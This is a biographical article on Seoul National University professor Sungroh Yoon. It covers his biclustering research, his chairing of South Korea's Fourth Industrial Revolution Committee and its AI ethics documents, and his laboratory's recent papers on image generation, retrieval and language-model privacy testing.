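# Sungroh Yoon: Seoul National University machine learning professor and AI policy adviser

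## Education, academic posts and honours

Sungroh Yoon (윤성로) is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University and leads its Data Science and AI Laboratory. From 2020 to 2022, Yoon chaired the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which advised the South Korean government on economic change driven by AI, data and connected devices. English-language Korean news reports often spell the name Yoon Sung-ro or Yoon Seong-ro.

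Machine learning means building programs by fitting them to data rather than writing their rules by hand. Bioinformatics uses computation to analyse biological data such as gene activity. Trustworthy AI is AI that meets requirements such as privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability, and the phrase is also a heading in Korean AI policy.

### Seoul and Stanford

Yoon came to machine learning through electrical engineering, the subject of all three degrees. Yoon received a bachelor's degree from Seoul National University in 1996 and a master's from Stanford University in 2002, according to a biographical note in *Discovering Coherent Biclusters from Gene Expression Data Using Zero-Suppressed Binary Decision Diagrams* (Yoon, Nardini and colleagues, 2005). The laboratory's staff page, Seoul National University's *People*, lists the degrees without the years.

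Yoon probably received the Stanford doctorate around the turn of 2006. The thesis, *Genomic Data Mining Enhanced by Symbolic Manipulation of Boolean Functions* (Yoon, 2005), is dated October 2005 on its title page and 2006 in its copyright line. The faculty list of Seoul National University's AI programme shows Yoon as a research assistant at Stanford from 2000 to 2005 and a postdoctoral fellow there in 2006.

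Edward J. McCluskey supervised Yoon's master's research. Giovanni De Micheli, who works on integrated circuit design and the software engineers use for it, was the principal doctoral adviser. Russ Altman, who had written on the analysis of gene activity, was co-adviser, and Luca Benini of the University of Bologna sat on the committee. This mix of advisers partly explains why the thesis applies a technique from chip design to genes. Akiko Yamazaki and Jerry Yang, the co-founder of Yahoo, supported the work with a grant.

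### The doctoral research: biclustering

By the early 2000s, biologists had begun to use DNA microarrays, devices that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. They produce a table with a row for each gene and a column for each experimental condition, and each cell gives the gene's expression level, roughly how active it was. Such tables are hard to analyse with ordinary statistics because they have far more variables than observations, whereas a clinical study normally has more patients than variables. Yoon argued in the thesis that machine learning suits this kind of problem because the data are plentiful and noisy, and biology has no general theory at the molecular level to start from.

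The usual method was clustering, which compares the genes' rows across all the columns and puts each gene in one group. But a gene can have several functions, and biologists expect some genes to work together under certain conditions and almost independently under others. Comparing genes across every column can obscure a pattern that holds in only a few. Biclustering looks for a set of genes and a set of conditions at the same time, and a gene may belong to more than one bicluster.

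A small table with invented numbers shows the idea.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Gene B | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Gene C | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Gene D | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

No two genes stay a fixed distance apart across all four conditions. Without condition 3, gene A's values are 2, 5 and 4, and gene B's are always two higher, at 4, 7 and 6. Gene C's values of 1, 4 and 4 follow nearly the same pattern. Genes A, B and C form a bicluster under conditions 1, 2 and 4, while gene D follows a different pattern.

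Yoon and colleagues defined "nearly the same shape" by comparing two genes under two conditions at a time. Let x and y be the first gene's values under the two conditions, and z and w the second gene's. A group is a bicluster if |x − z − y + w| ≤ δ for every pair of genes and every pair of conditions in it, where δ is a tolerance that the user picks. The expression measures how much the gap between the two genes changes from one condition to the other. For genes A and B under conditions 1 and 2, it is |2 − 4 − 5 + 7| = 0. For A and C under conditions 2 and 4, it is |5 − 4 − 4 + 4| = 1, which passes if δ is 1. For A and B under conditions 2 and 3, it is |5 − 7 − 9 + 1| = 10, so condition 3 is excluded. The user also sets a minimum number of genes and of conditions, and the program keeps only maximal biclusters, which are those not contained in a larger valid one.

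A small δ tends to produce flat biclusters, in which the genes barely change. These can be useful for finding marker genes, whose steady activity distinguishes one type of sample from another. A larger δ lets in genes that vary widely together, which is useful for studying shared regulation, but the match between them is looser and the search takes longer.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledged that this definition was essentially the one Wang and colleagues had published in 2002 under the name pClustering, and their first step also resembles that method. They contributed the rest of the search. Biclustering is NP-hard, which means computer scientists expect no method to be fast on every input, and a table with thousands of genes has too many possible subsets to try one by one.

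The search starts with pairs, which take little computation. For each pair of genes, the program finds the largest sets of conditions under which the two agree. In the table above, with δ at 1 and a minimum size of three by three, the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C all give conditions 1, 2 and 4, and no pair with D reaches three conditions. The only candidate set of conditions is therefore {1, 2, 4}. The program then finds the largest sets of genes that agree for each pair of conditions. The pairs 1–2, 1–4 and 2–4 all give {A, B, C}, so the bicluster consists of genes A, B and C under conditions 1, 2 and 4.

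On real data, one pair of conditions can yield many gene sets, and the program has to intersect every set from one pair with every set from the next. It does this with the chip-design technique, a zero-suppressed binary decision diagram (ZBDD), which holds a whole collection of sets in one branching diagram. Each node stands for a gene, with one branch for the sets that contain it and another for those that do not. Sets with members in common can share parts of the diagram, and the diagram omits any node whose "contains" branch leads to no sets, so absent genes take up no space. This suits gene sets because each holds a small fraction of the thousands of genes in the table. To intersect two collections, the program splits each at its topmost gene, which leaves four smaller intersections, and repeats the process on those without having to write out all the intermediate sets.

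The program also saves partial answers. Four conditions contain six pairs, which would take five intersections, or three if the answer for three of those conditions is already in memory.

The resulting method is exact, meaning that it finds every bicluster that meets the user's settings, whereas a heuristic would find some of them. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of columns, but this caused little trouble in practice because gene tables of the time had many rows and few columns. The yeast data that Yoon and colleagues used had 2,884 genes and 17 conditions. On those data, and on artificial tables with 100 columns and up to 12,000 rows, their program tended to finish sooner than the alternatives they tried, including pClustering.

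The method's speed is easier to check than the biological meaning of its biclusters, for which the evidence is decent but thinner. Yoon and colleagues took 30 groups of yeast genes that other researchers had already identified. For each group, they compared the best-matching bicluster from their method with the best-matching one from an older method by Cheng and Church. On a score where lower means a closer match, theirs averaged 58.4 and the older method's 96.5. The two sets of scores overlapped a good deal, and a score picked at random from the newer method would be better than one from the older method about three times in four. Keeping only the best match for each group also favours whichever method returns more biclusters, so these figures are weak evidence about a typical bicluster. In a second test, on 4,026 genes from normal and cancerous cell samples in a lymphoma study, the newer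 method's biclusters separated the known classes more accurately than those of the competing methods.

The thesis extended the method. Yoon noticed that under many of the competing definitions of a bicluster, any smaller block cut from a valid bicluster is also valid. In the example, genes A and B still pass without gene C. Yoon called biclusters with this property nested and built a general version of the algorithm that could find any type of nested bicluster. All the tests ran on computers, and Yoon wrote that laboratory experiments might still be needed.

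The rows and columns can also represent things other than genes and conditions. *Co-clustering* (Yoon, Benini and De Micheli, 2007), a two-page summary that uses another name for biclustering, reports results from other pairings, including genes and clinical traits such as tumour size. The researchers first calculated how strongly each gene's activity correlated with each trait across patients, then searched the table of correlations. In public data on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, they found 43 statistically significant groups. They cautioned that correlation does not always imply causation.

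Another pairing was microRNAs, which are short molecules, and the genes whose output they reduce. One microRNA can act on several genes and several microRNAs can act on one, so the pattern is hard to see by eye and well suited to biclustering. The search predicted about 400 groups of microRNAs and genes in the human genome. One group contained two microRNAs from a stretch of chromosome 13 that is missing in several types of cancer, which is suggestive but doesn't show that the group works together in a living cell.

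### From Intel to Seoul National University

After his doctorate, Yoon stayed at Stanford for postdoctoral work in 2006. His laboratory's page lists the departments of electrical engineering and genetics, while the AI programme's faculty list mentions only electrical engineering. A joint appointment is plausible given the subject of his thesis.

Yoon then worked at Intel's headquarters in Santa Clara, California, from 2006 to 2007. The job title also varies, from "senior engineer" on the laboratory's page to a Korean title usually translated as "senior researcher" on the programme's, but both most likely describe the same job. The co-clustering summary, submitted in July 2006 and published a year later, lists Intel as Yoon's employer and Stanford as the previous one.

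Yoon returned to Korea in 2007 as an assistant professor of electrical engineering at Korea University in Seoul, held the post until 2012, and then joined the faculty of Seoul National University. An earlier version of Seoul National University's *People* lists Yoon as an associate professor. Yoon still held that rank when *Deep Learning in Bioinformatics* (Yoon, 2016) reviewed a field that had changed a great deal since the thesis. The promotion to full professor therefore came after March 2016, but the university doesn't give the date.

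Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In the review, Yoon attributed its rise to large data sets, parallel computing and better algorithms. The review sorts the research by the kind of biological data (molecular data such as DNA sequences, medical images, and signals recorded from the body) and by the type of network. One of its examples is the search for splice junctions in DNA, the points where a cell cuts and rejoins the copied genetic message. The aim is still to find patterns in biological data, as in 2005, but the method is quite different. A neural network learns from examples what to look for, while the biclustering program followed a rule its developers had written.

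Yoon returned to Stanford as a visiting professor in neuroscience in 2016 and 2017. Seoul National University lists Yoon as vice chair of the department of electrical and computer engineering from 2017 to 2019 and as associate dean of the College of Engineering from 2019 to 2021. Yoon was still associate dean when the committee chairmanship began in February 2020.

In a news report from that month, *Professor Yoon Sung-ro of Seoul National University Appointed as Chair*, Ryu also described Yoon as planning director of the university's Artificial Intelligence Institute and a former deputy director of the applied technology department at its Big Data Institute. Ryu used the title "vice dean" for the engineering post, presumably a different translation of the same Korean title. Neither the university nor Ryu explained what any of these posts involved, so it is unclear how much of the work concerned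 AI research and how much was administration.

The university's entry for Yoon lists degrees and posts but no prizes or fellowships. Ryu's account of Yoon's career includes none either.

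## Government work and public statements on AI

### The Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee

President Moon Jae-in's administration set up the Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee in 2017. In the South Korean government's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019*, Moon said that he had launched it right after the inauguration and that it had chosen data, networks and AI as the new industries to support. Chang Byung-gyu, founder of the video game company Krafton, chaired the committee until 2020.

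The committee was mostly an advisory body, made up of government members and private members from universities, companies and civic groups. It recommended policies, reviewed plans that involved several ministries and looked for regulations to change. Koo reports in *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term* that one of its officials called it a "deliberative and decision-making body", but its decisions on AI seem to have consisted of reviewing documents that a ministry had drafted.

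On 13 February 2020 the presidential office announced that Yoon would take over the next day, for a term ending on 13 February 2021. Ryu reported that spokesperson Kang Min-seok called Yoon a leading Korean authority on AI and big data, with long experience of joint projects between companies, universities and research institutes. Kang expected Yoon to talk closely with all three and to push for new industries and regulatory reform.

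### The programme of February 2020

Yoon held a press conference in Seoul five days into the job and spoke largely about regulation. Bu gives the fullest account in *Yoon Sung-ro "Committed to Regulatory Innovation... Tada Needs Coexistence with Existing Industries"*. Yoon said, "When performing CPR, one does not worry about broken ribs," and compared innovation to a locomotive that would be hard to build if the government imposed rules in advance because people might climb aboard.

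These comparisons make different arguments. The locomotive comparison is about timing, and someone could accept it and still want strict rules once the technology is in use. The CPR remark is about accepting some harm because the alternative is worse, an argument that holds only if Korean technology really was in an emergency. Yoon said the matter was urgent because differences in regulation lead to differences in technological capability. That is plausible, but Yoon offered no evidence for it in the reported remarks.

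The committee planned to create an internal regulatory improvement team and send people to companies to hear what was holding them back. Private members would look for rules to change in their own fields. Yoon also said that the committee had taken on the role of an "AI National Committee" and would concentrate on AI that year. It aimed to let anyone who wanted AI use it "like the internet", so that it would not belong to particular companies or classes.

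On the day of the press conference, a Seoul court acquitted Lee Jae-woong and Park Jae-wook, the heads of Socar and VCNC, of breaking passenger transport law through the van-hailing service Tada. Yoon was cautious about commenting on a continuing dispute, but praised Tada as innovative technology and as an effort to join the regulated system. Yoon also said that Tada had to coexist with existing industries and that the government should help settle the matter, but did not specify which rules should change.

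Yoon also answered criticism that the committee was "nominal and ineffective", saying it would improve by cooperating closely with the government, particularly the president's digital innovation secretary and the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for AI policy.

Two months later the committee conceded much of the criticism. Bu reports in *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function, Reflecting on "Tada Issue" Response* that the committee assessed its first two terms at its 15th plenary meeting on 28 April 2020. It took credit for building public agreement behind amendments to Korea's three main data laws, but said it had failed to lead the discussion of sensitive issues such as Tada and had not done much to change government policy. The assessment concerned the years under Chang, since Yoon had barely started.

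The same meeting approved a plan for the committee's third term. The committee would make recommendations two or three times a year instead of once, timed so that ministries could draft policies in response. It would hold quarterly plenaries, set up special committees on digital healthcare and smart cities, and run a "data ombudsman" to help implement the new data laws. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, it also planned to set up a task force on remote learning and to work on misinformation and privacy violations.

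The committee held its 22nd plenary on 13 May 2021, its seventh meeting in a little over a year. A quarterly schedule would have required about four, but the number of meetings does not show how much influence the committee had.

### A larger committee with the prime minister as co-chair

The membership changed considerably during Yoon's time. The first line-up below comes from Bu's *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches*, and the second from Koo.

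| | March 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoon | The prime minister and Yoon |
| Private members | 20 | 19, plus Yoon |
| Government members | 6 | 13, plus the prime minister |
| Total | 26 | 34 |

The 2020 figures add up only if Yoon was one of the 20 private members. If so, the number of private members stayed the same, while the number of government members rose from 6 to 14, or from 23% of the committee to 41%.

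The change probably raised the committee's standing within the government, because the prime minister outranks the ministers whose cooperation the committee needed. Yoon had promised closer cooperation. The committee also lost some independence, since Yoon went from sole chair to "private chairman" and a body with that many officials on it is less of an outside critic.

The committee also became the "control tower" for national data policy. Yoon had argued for something similar at a conference the committee hosted on 27 November 2020, telling the ambassadors of Colombia, France and the Netherlands that Korea needed a national chief data officer, according to Jo (2020), in *AI Will Determine the Fate of Nations*. That proposal was for a single responsible official rather than a committee, and there is no direct evidence that it led to the committee's new role.

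### The AI ethics standards of December 2020

Two of the government's main documents on AI ethics came before the committee while Yoon was chair. The first was the national AI ethics standards. The full text is in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능(AI) 윤리기준* (roughly "Human-Centred AI Ethics Standards", 2020).

The 2019 national strategy had already called for such standards. In April 2020 the ministry had a research group of specialists in AI and ethics compare existing Korean and foreign principles and write a draft. The ministry then spent three months consulting academics, companies and civic groups. It published the draft on 27 November and held a public hearing on 7 December. Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* that the committee was to review the text before it became final. The ministry and the Korea Information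 Society Development Institute, a government research institute, presented the finished version at the committee's plenary on 23 December.

The standards put "humanity" above all else and derive three principles from it. The first is human dignity, which means that people have a value no machine can replace and that AI must not harm their lives or their physical or mental health. The second is the common good of society, which includes access to AI for people whom technology tends to leave behind. The third is that AI should be a tool for human life and serve that purpose by ethical means. Ten requirements make these principles more concrete.

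| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect for the rights and freedoms in democratic values and international law |
| Privacy | Protection at every stage, with as little misuse of personal information as possible |
| Diversity | Less bias by sex, age, disability, region, race or religion, and benefits for everyone |
| No harm | No use of AI to injure people, directly or indirectly, and preparation for bad outcomes |
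| Public benefit | Use for the common interest, and education about AI's good and bad effects |
| Solidarity | Fair participation, regard for future generations and international cooperation |
| Data management | Use of data only for its intended purpose, with checks on quality and bias |
| Accountability | A clear division of responsibility among developers, providers and users |
| Safety | Prevention of hazards, and a way for users to take control after a clear error |
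| Transparency | Explanations suited to the situation, and advance notice of AI use and its risks |

The ministry described the standards as a moral and self-regulatory norm rather than a law or an enforceable guideline, and said that they should not hold back research or put unfair burdens on companies. It also declined to rank the principles. When they conflict, for example because a detailed explanation of a decision might expose someone's personal data, the standards leave the people affected to discuss a compromise. That is sensible for a general document, but a company could defend almost any reasonable trade-off as compliant.

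The standards are rules for tools that people build and use. According to an appendix, they do not presuppose "strong AI", meaning systems that are sentient, self-aware and able to think and act for themselves, and they do not treat AI as an independent person.

The committee's contribution to the standards is unclear. The ministry's account of their development credits the research group, the outside experts and the public hearing, and mentions the committee only as the place where the standards were announced. The OECD's AI policy database entry, *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, lists the ministry as the responsible body. Yoon chaired the committee when it reviewed the standards, but nothing indicates that Yoon wrote or altered any of them.

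The South Korean government's *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a roadmap for changing laws and regulations on AI, was due to be confirmed at a separate inter-ministerial meeting on 24 December, the day after the committee's plenary. It contained 30 tasks, 18 to promote the industry and 12 to prevent harm. They covered topics such as copyright reform, legal personhood for AI and the fairness of algorithms.

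In May 2026 the ministry published draft national principles that carried forward the 2020 standards and took account of the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, according to the technology news site Digital Today. The final version, published that August, has three core values and seven guiding principles, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026). Human dignity and the common good remain from 2020, while the sustainability of humanity replaces the principle about technology's purpose. The new principles aren't binding either. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, pointed out that there are no sanctions for ignoring them.

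### The trustworthy AI strategy of May 2021

The second document followed a scandal over Iruda, a chatbot that the startup Scatter Lab released around the end of 2020 and withdrew within weeks, after it produced hateful remarks about sexual minorities. Cha reported in *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'* that the company had trained the chatbot on private KakaoTalk conversations without the users' consent. The ministry presented its response at the committee's 22nd plenary on 13 May 2021.

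The South Korean government's *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* (2021), or "Strategy for Realizing Trustworthy AI", was meant to put the ethics standards into practice by 2025. It breaks trustworthiness into five main elements:

- Safety: the system's decisions do not lead to harm to people or the environment.
- Explainability: people can understand the grounds for a result, or can at least analyse how it came about if something goes wrong.
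- Transparency: users can know about and inspect how the system works and what it consists of.
- Robustness: the system keeps working as intended under outside interference or extreme conditions.
- Fairness: the system does not reach conclusions that discriminate against particular groups.

Developers would start with a guidebook of technical and ethical requirements, test their product against it, and could then apply for a certificate. Riskier products would need more testing. In one example, a self-driving car needs all five listed safety checks, while a chatbot needs only the check for keeping abnormal data out of its training. Industry associations would run the certification, which would be voluntary. The government would consider issuing its own certificates only for fields such as medicine and transport.

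The strategy went further than the ethics standards on high-risk AI. The government intended to require companies to tell people beforehand that a service used such a system, though this depended on a new or amended law. Cha reported that users would also be able to refuse the service, ask for an explanation and object to the result, but the government promised only to study those rights over the medium to long term.

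The government made firmer commitments to research, budgeting 45 billion won for explainability and 20 billion won for fairness from 2022 to 2026. It was still planning a programme on robustness. It also planned to assess AI's effects on society, starting with public services. One of its targets was to rank fifth in the world for responsible use of AI. South Korea had ranked 21st of 34 countries on that measure in a 2020 index by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

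The ministry was again in charge. The strategy's chart of who would carry it out lists the ministry, several research and standards bodies, other ministries and the private sector, but not the committee. Jo's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability* describes a follow-up seminar in November 2021, at which the ministry and two partner institutes collected opinions on the guidebook, an ethics checklist and a plan for teaching AI ethics.

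### The committee's influence and its end

The charge of ineffectiveness was largely right about the first two terms, by the committee's own account. Its record under Yoon is more mixed. Yoon delivered the promised cooperation with the government, and the committee gave ministries and outside experts a regular place to discuss AI policy. But it seems to have reviewed the two ethics documents and hosted discussion of them more than it originated the policy in them. It may have had more effect on data policy or individual regulations, where ministry records would not necessarily show its influence.

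Yoon stayed on as chair after the original term ended in February 2021. In December 2021 Yoon was still chair and was due to discuss the effects of the fourth industrial revolution with the heads of three government institutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4th Industrial Revolution Committee to Host '4th Industrial Revolution Global Policy Conference'*. The chairmanship ended in 2022, though the exact date is unclear.

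The committee closed soon after the Moon administration ended. The next president, Yoon Suk Yeol, planned to cut the number of presidential committees from about 20 to five, and by August 2022 news reports listed this one among those to close. Because the plan covered most of the committees, its inclusion is little evidence of how well it had worked. Shin, a former chairman of the telecoms company Hanaro Telecom, argued in *Expand — not dismantle — the committee* that the government should enlarge it instead.

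### Yoon's views on AI risk

Yoon's reported remarks as chair are mostly about growth, access and regulation. In March 2020 Yoon wanted AI to contribute to "national development and social integration" and spoke of a "warm future". In April Yoon said the pandemic had drawn new attention to AI, data and online services and made regulatory reform more pressing. That November Yoon called for a chief data officer and for the use of AI in industries where Korea was already competitive. In May 2021 Yoon promised to work on unsolved problems in data and AI and to help speed up the move to a digital economy.

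None of these remarks deals with catastrophic risk from AI or with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They contain little about ethics beyond fair access, and nothing specific about training AI specialists. These omissions are weak evidence of Yoon's views, because a committee chair speaks partly for the government and Yoon's own laboratory has studied privacy and responsible AI. The remarks also date from 2020 and 2021, before far more capable systems arrived, so they don't show what Yoon thinks about AI risk now.

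### Later presidential bodies on AI

The chairmanship is Yoon's only known government post. In 2024 South Korea's government launched a Presidential Committee on AI with Yeom Jaeho, the president of Taejae University, as vice chairman. The presidential office also named the heads of the committee's five subcommittees, and Yoon was not among them. Oh Hye-yeon of the university KAIST, a private member of the earlier committee in 2020 and 2021, took charge of the subcommittee on safety and trust.

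The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy now coordinates AI policy and decides its direction. Nam (2026) reports in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that President Lee Jae Myung heads the council and that Ha Jung-woo, who used to run an AI centre at Naver Cloud, became its standing vice chairman in August 2026. Yoon holds neither post and is not known to have any part in the council, although an ordinary seat would attract much less notice.

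## The Data Science and AI Laboratory and Yoon's present position

Yoon still heads the laboratory and is a professor in both Seoul National University's department of electrical and computer engineering and its Interdisciplinary Program in AI. The department's faculty list gives Yoon's fields as deep learning, data-driven AI and "intelligent bio". Yoon has no confirmed current role at a company, learned society or institute outside the university.

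### From biological data to language models and robots

The laboratory has 44 graduate students, three postdoctoral researchers and a research professor, according to Seoul National University's current staff page. An older version of the page, undated but from Yoon's years as an associate professor, shows how much the research has changed. The table counts students by the interests they list, and many list several.

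| | Older page | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| All graduate students | 29 | 44 |
| Biological or medical data | 12 | 3 |
| Solid-state drives | 3 | 0 |
| Large language models | 0 | 14 |
| Robotics and physical AI | 0 | 8 |
| Responsible AI or interpretability | 0 | 7 |

Only three students on the older page listed deep learning, which now underlies most of the laboratory's work. The robotics row includes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Other students work on 3D reconstruction, speech and time series.

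Yoon continues to do medical and scientific research, often with outside partners. Recent journal papers listed by Seoul National University cover kidney disease, solar cell materials and the links between microRNAs and diseases. Yoon also studied microRNAs around the time of the doctorate.

The publication list at Seoul National University has 6 papers for 2012, 23 for 2020, a peak of 33 for 2021, when Yoon was chairing the Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee, 26 for 2025, and 21 for 2026 by mid-July. Papers can take a year or more to appear, so the counts don't show how Yoon divided time between the committee and the laboratory, but the laboratory clearly remained very active.

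The staff page lists about 90 former members, roughly 25 of them at Samsung companies and 18 at universities. Others are at Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft, LG Chem and Hyundai. The page gives affiliations without job titles, so a university affiliation could mean a professorship or a more junior post. At least two former members, Jungbeom Lee of Korea University and Jisoo Mok of the research university DGIST, still work with Yoon, and each was a corresponding author alongside Yoon on a 2026 paper.

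### Missing objects in generated images

A text-to-image model given the prompt "a photo of a car and a book" sometimes draws the car and leaves out the book. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this failure inside the model and used them to correct the omission. They presented the work in July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

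Baek and colleagues studied two models, FLUX.1-Dev and SD3.5-Medium, which turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. Both models process the words of the prompt and the patches of the image in one sequence, and components called attention heads pass information between them. The internal numbers for the word "book" therefore change as the image develops. The researchers wanted to know whether they could tell from those numbers that the book was missing from the image.

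They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers without changing the model. They generated images from two-object prompts, used two existing vision systems to label each object as present or missing, and kept the cases where the systems agreed. They then trained a probe for each of FLUX's 1,368 attention heads. Probes in the early layers did little better than chance, but the best, in the middle layers, was right 91.0% of the time. The top 300 all exceeded 80% accuracy.

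Their correction, Omission Signal Intervention, strengthens the signal that an object is missing. This may sound backwards, but the researchers reasoned that the signal also helps to drive the model to draw the object. For each head, they took the average key vector for missing objects and subtracted the average for present ones. A key vector is a list of numbers that affects how strongly the rest of the sequence draws on a word. They scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction θ, and then changed the word's key vector k as follows:

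k ← k + ασθ

Here σ is how much the key vectors normally vary along that direction, and α is the strength of the correction. As an invented example, suppose a head's key vectors have two entries and average (3, 1) for missing objects and (0, 5) for present ones. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so θ is (0.6, −0.8). If σ is 0.2 and α is 5, the program adds (0.6, −0.8) to the key vector for "book". In FLUX it does this in the best 300 heads for the first 15 of 30 steps, and the model needs no retraining.

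The table gives FLUX's accuracy on prompts with two to six objects. For comparison, the researchers shifted the key vectors in a random direction and in the opposite direction.

| Objects | FLUX alone | Random direction | Opposite direction | Omission Signal Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 84% | 72% | 92% |
| 3 | 63% | 65% | 40% | 71% |
| 4 | 44% | 53% | 15% | 64% |
| 5 | 29% | 32% | 6% | 40% |
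| 6 | 18% | 30% | 2% | 40% |

Average accuracy rose from 47% to 61% on FLUX and from 55% to 64% on SD3.5. Two competing methods each reached 53% on FLUX. The two-object result is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers also used two-object prompts to train the probes and choose the settings. The random direction also produced about half of the gain at four and six objects, so some of the benefit may come simply from disturbing the model.

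Another test gives better evidence that the signal itself matters. The researchers regenerated 100 images in which FLUX had left out an object. The missing object appeared in 70 images when they applied the correction to its word, but in only 14 when they applied it to the words for objects already in the picture.

The method also helped with neglected attributes. FLUX's score rose from 0.50 to 0.58 for shapes and from 0.64 to 0.70 for textures, but barely changed for colours. The main side effect is that the model sometimes draws extra copies of an object. Baek and colleagues have not tested the method on vaguer requests, such as one for a beautiful picture.

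Kanghyun Baek, a doctoral student, is the first author. Yoon is the last of the five authors and one of two corresponding authors, which in this field usually indicates supervision. The byline lists Yoon under four of the university's research institutes (AIIS, ASRI, INMC and ISRC) but gives no position in any of them. The Ministry of Science and ICT supplied much of the funding, partly through its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, but research grants do not make Yoon a government adviser.

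### Helping a language model use search results

A language model can also miss information that a search has already found. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's input. Much of that text may be irrelevant and can lead the model to a wrong answer. In *Verbal-R3*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried adding a short commentary on each document, called a verbal annotation, that explains which parts are relevant to the search query and why. They presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

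They began with a version of Search-R1, an existing system that alternates between searching and reasoning, that has 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On average across seven sets of questions, its answers exactly matched the reference answer 38.75% of the time with the original documents, 37.78% with paraphrased documents and 41.92% with annotations. Clearer wording alone evidently didn't help. But a model with about 120 billion parameters wrote the annotations, so some of the gain may have come from this much larger model doing part of the reasoning.

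Verbal-R3 therefore uses a small model for the annotations. Suppose someone asks where the director of a certain film was born:

1. A model called the Generator writes a search query for the director's name.
2. A search program fetches 15 documents.
3. A second model, the Verbal Reranker, annotates each document and scores its relevance from 1 to 5.
4. The Generator receives the three best annotations, and either searches again, this time for the director's birthplace, or answers.

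The researchers trained the Verbal Reranker to imitate annotations by the 120-billion-parameter model. They trained the Generator by reinforcement learning, in which it makes several attempts at a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. For example, if four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training makes the first two attempts more likely and the last two less likely. The actual rewards also give some credit for following the required format.

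With a 3-billion-parameter Generator, Verbal-R3 scored 45.36%, against 38.75% for Search-R1 at the same size. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 48.30% and 41.90%. The smaller Verbal-R3 also beat the larger Search-R1, even though its two models total only about 6 billion parameters. Verbal-R3 helped most on questions that need several searches, where more irrelevant text can build up.

Annotations account for less of this improvement than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. A version that ranked documents in the same way but gave the Generator their full text scored 42.73%. About 4.0 points of the smaller system's gain therefore come from ranking and any other differences from Search-R1, and about 2.6 come from annotations.

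Park and colleagues also used the relevance scores to save computation when the system attempts a question several times and takes a majority vote. The system continues a search query with probability (s/b)^7.5, where s is the best score among the documents that query found and b is the best score for any query in the same line of reasoning. If b is 5, the system always continues a query with a score of 5, but continues one with a score of 4 about 19% of the time and one with a score of 3 about 2% of the time. The smaller system scored 47.18% this way, compared with 47.26% for ordinary majority voting, and made 45% fewer calls to the Verbal Reranker.

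The system still needs a second model, and mistakes in its annotations can accumulate over several searches. The researchers tested it on a fixed collection of documents, so its performance on the live web is unknown. Sangkwon Park, a doctoral student, and Donghun Kang, a master's student, are equal first authors, while Yoon and Mok are the corresponding authors. Samsung Electronics was among the funders.

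### Privacy and interpretability

Yoon's work on trustworthy AI includes ProPILE, a tool that lets people test whether a language model might reveal their personal data. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) designed it because developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, which can include the details of people who have never used one. Yoon is fifth of the six authors and a corresponding author with Seong Joon Oh of the University of Tübingen and Parameter Lab. The first author, Siwon Kim of Seoul National University, did the work as an intern at Parameter Lab. The other authors were at NAVER AI Lab and the University of Luxembourg. *ProPILE* was a Spotlight paper at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference.

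Mina Seo, an invented person with the email address mina.seo@example.com and the phone number 555-0142, wants to know whether a model links the number to the name. Seo puts the name and email address into several prompt templates that lead up to a phone number, sends each prompt repeatedly, and checks whether 555-0142 appears in the replies.

Some services also report how probable each piece of a reply is, which makes the test more sensitive. If the model splits 555-0142 into three pieces with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the probability of the whole number is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or about once in 1,000 tries. A probability much higher than that of a stranger's number after the same prompt would suggest that the model links 555-0142 to Seo.

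Kim and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model whose training data were public. From those data they collected the names, phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses of 10,000 people, and smaller details, such as relatives and universities, about others. On average, the model gave the correct detail a higher probability than a random person's detail for all five types of data, though the difference for universities was not statistically significant. Adding a phone number to the name made the model about five times as likely to produce the exact email address.

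These results do not always mean the model had memorised someone's data. A model could infer an email address from a name, or an area code from a postal address, and a comparison with a random person would not rule this out. The researchers also warned that their automated collection may have matched some details to the wrong people.

A company with full access to its own model can run a stronger test. Kim and colleagues placed 20 adjustable vectors in front of the prompt, tuned them on 128 people's records from the training data to draw out phone numbers, and then tested them on the other 10,000 people. The rate of exact matches rose from 0.0047% with five handwritten prompts to 1.3% or 1.5% (the paper gives both figures). Tuning on only 16 records raised it to 0.12%. Ordinary prompts can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. This finding doesn't show which privacy rules Yoon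 would favour.

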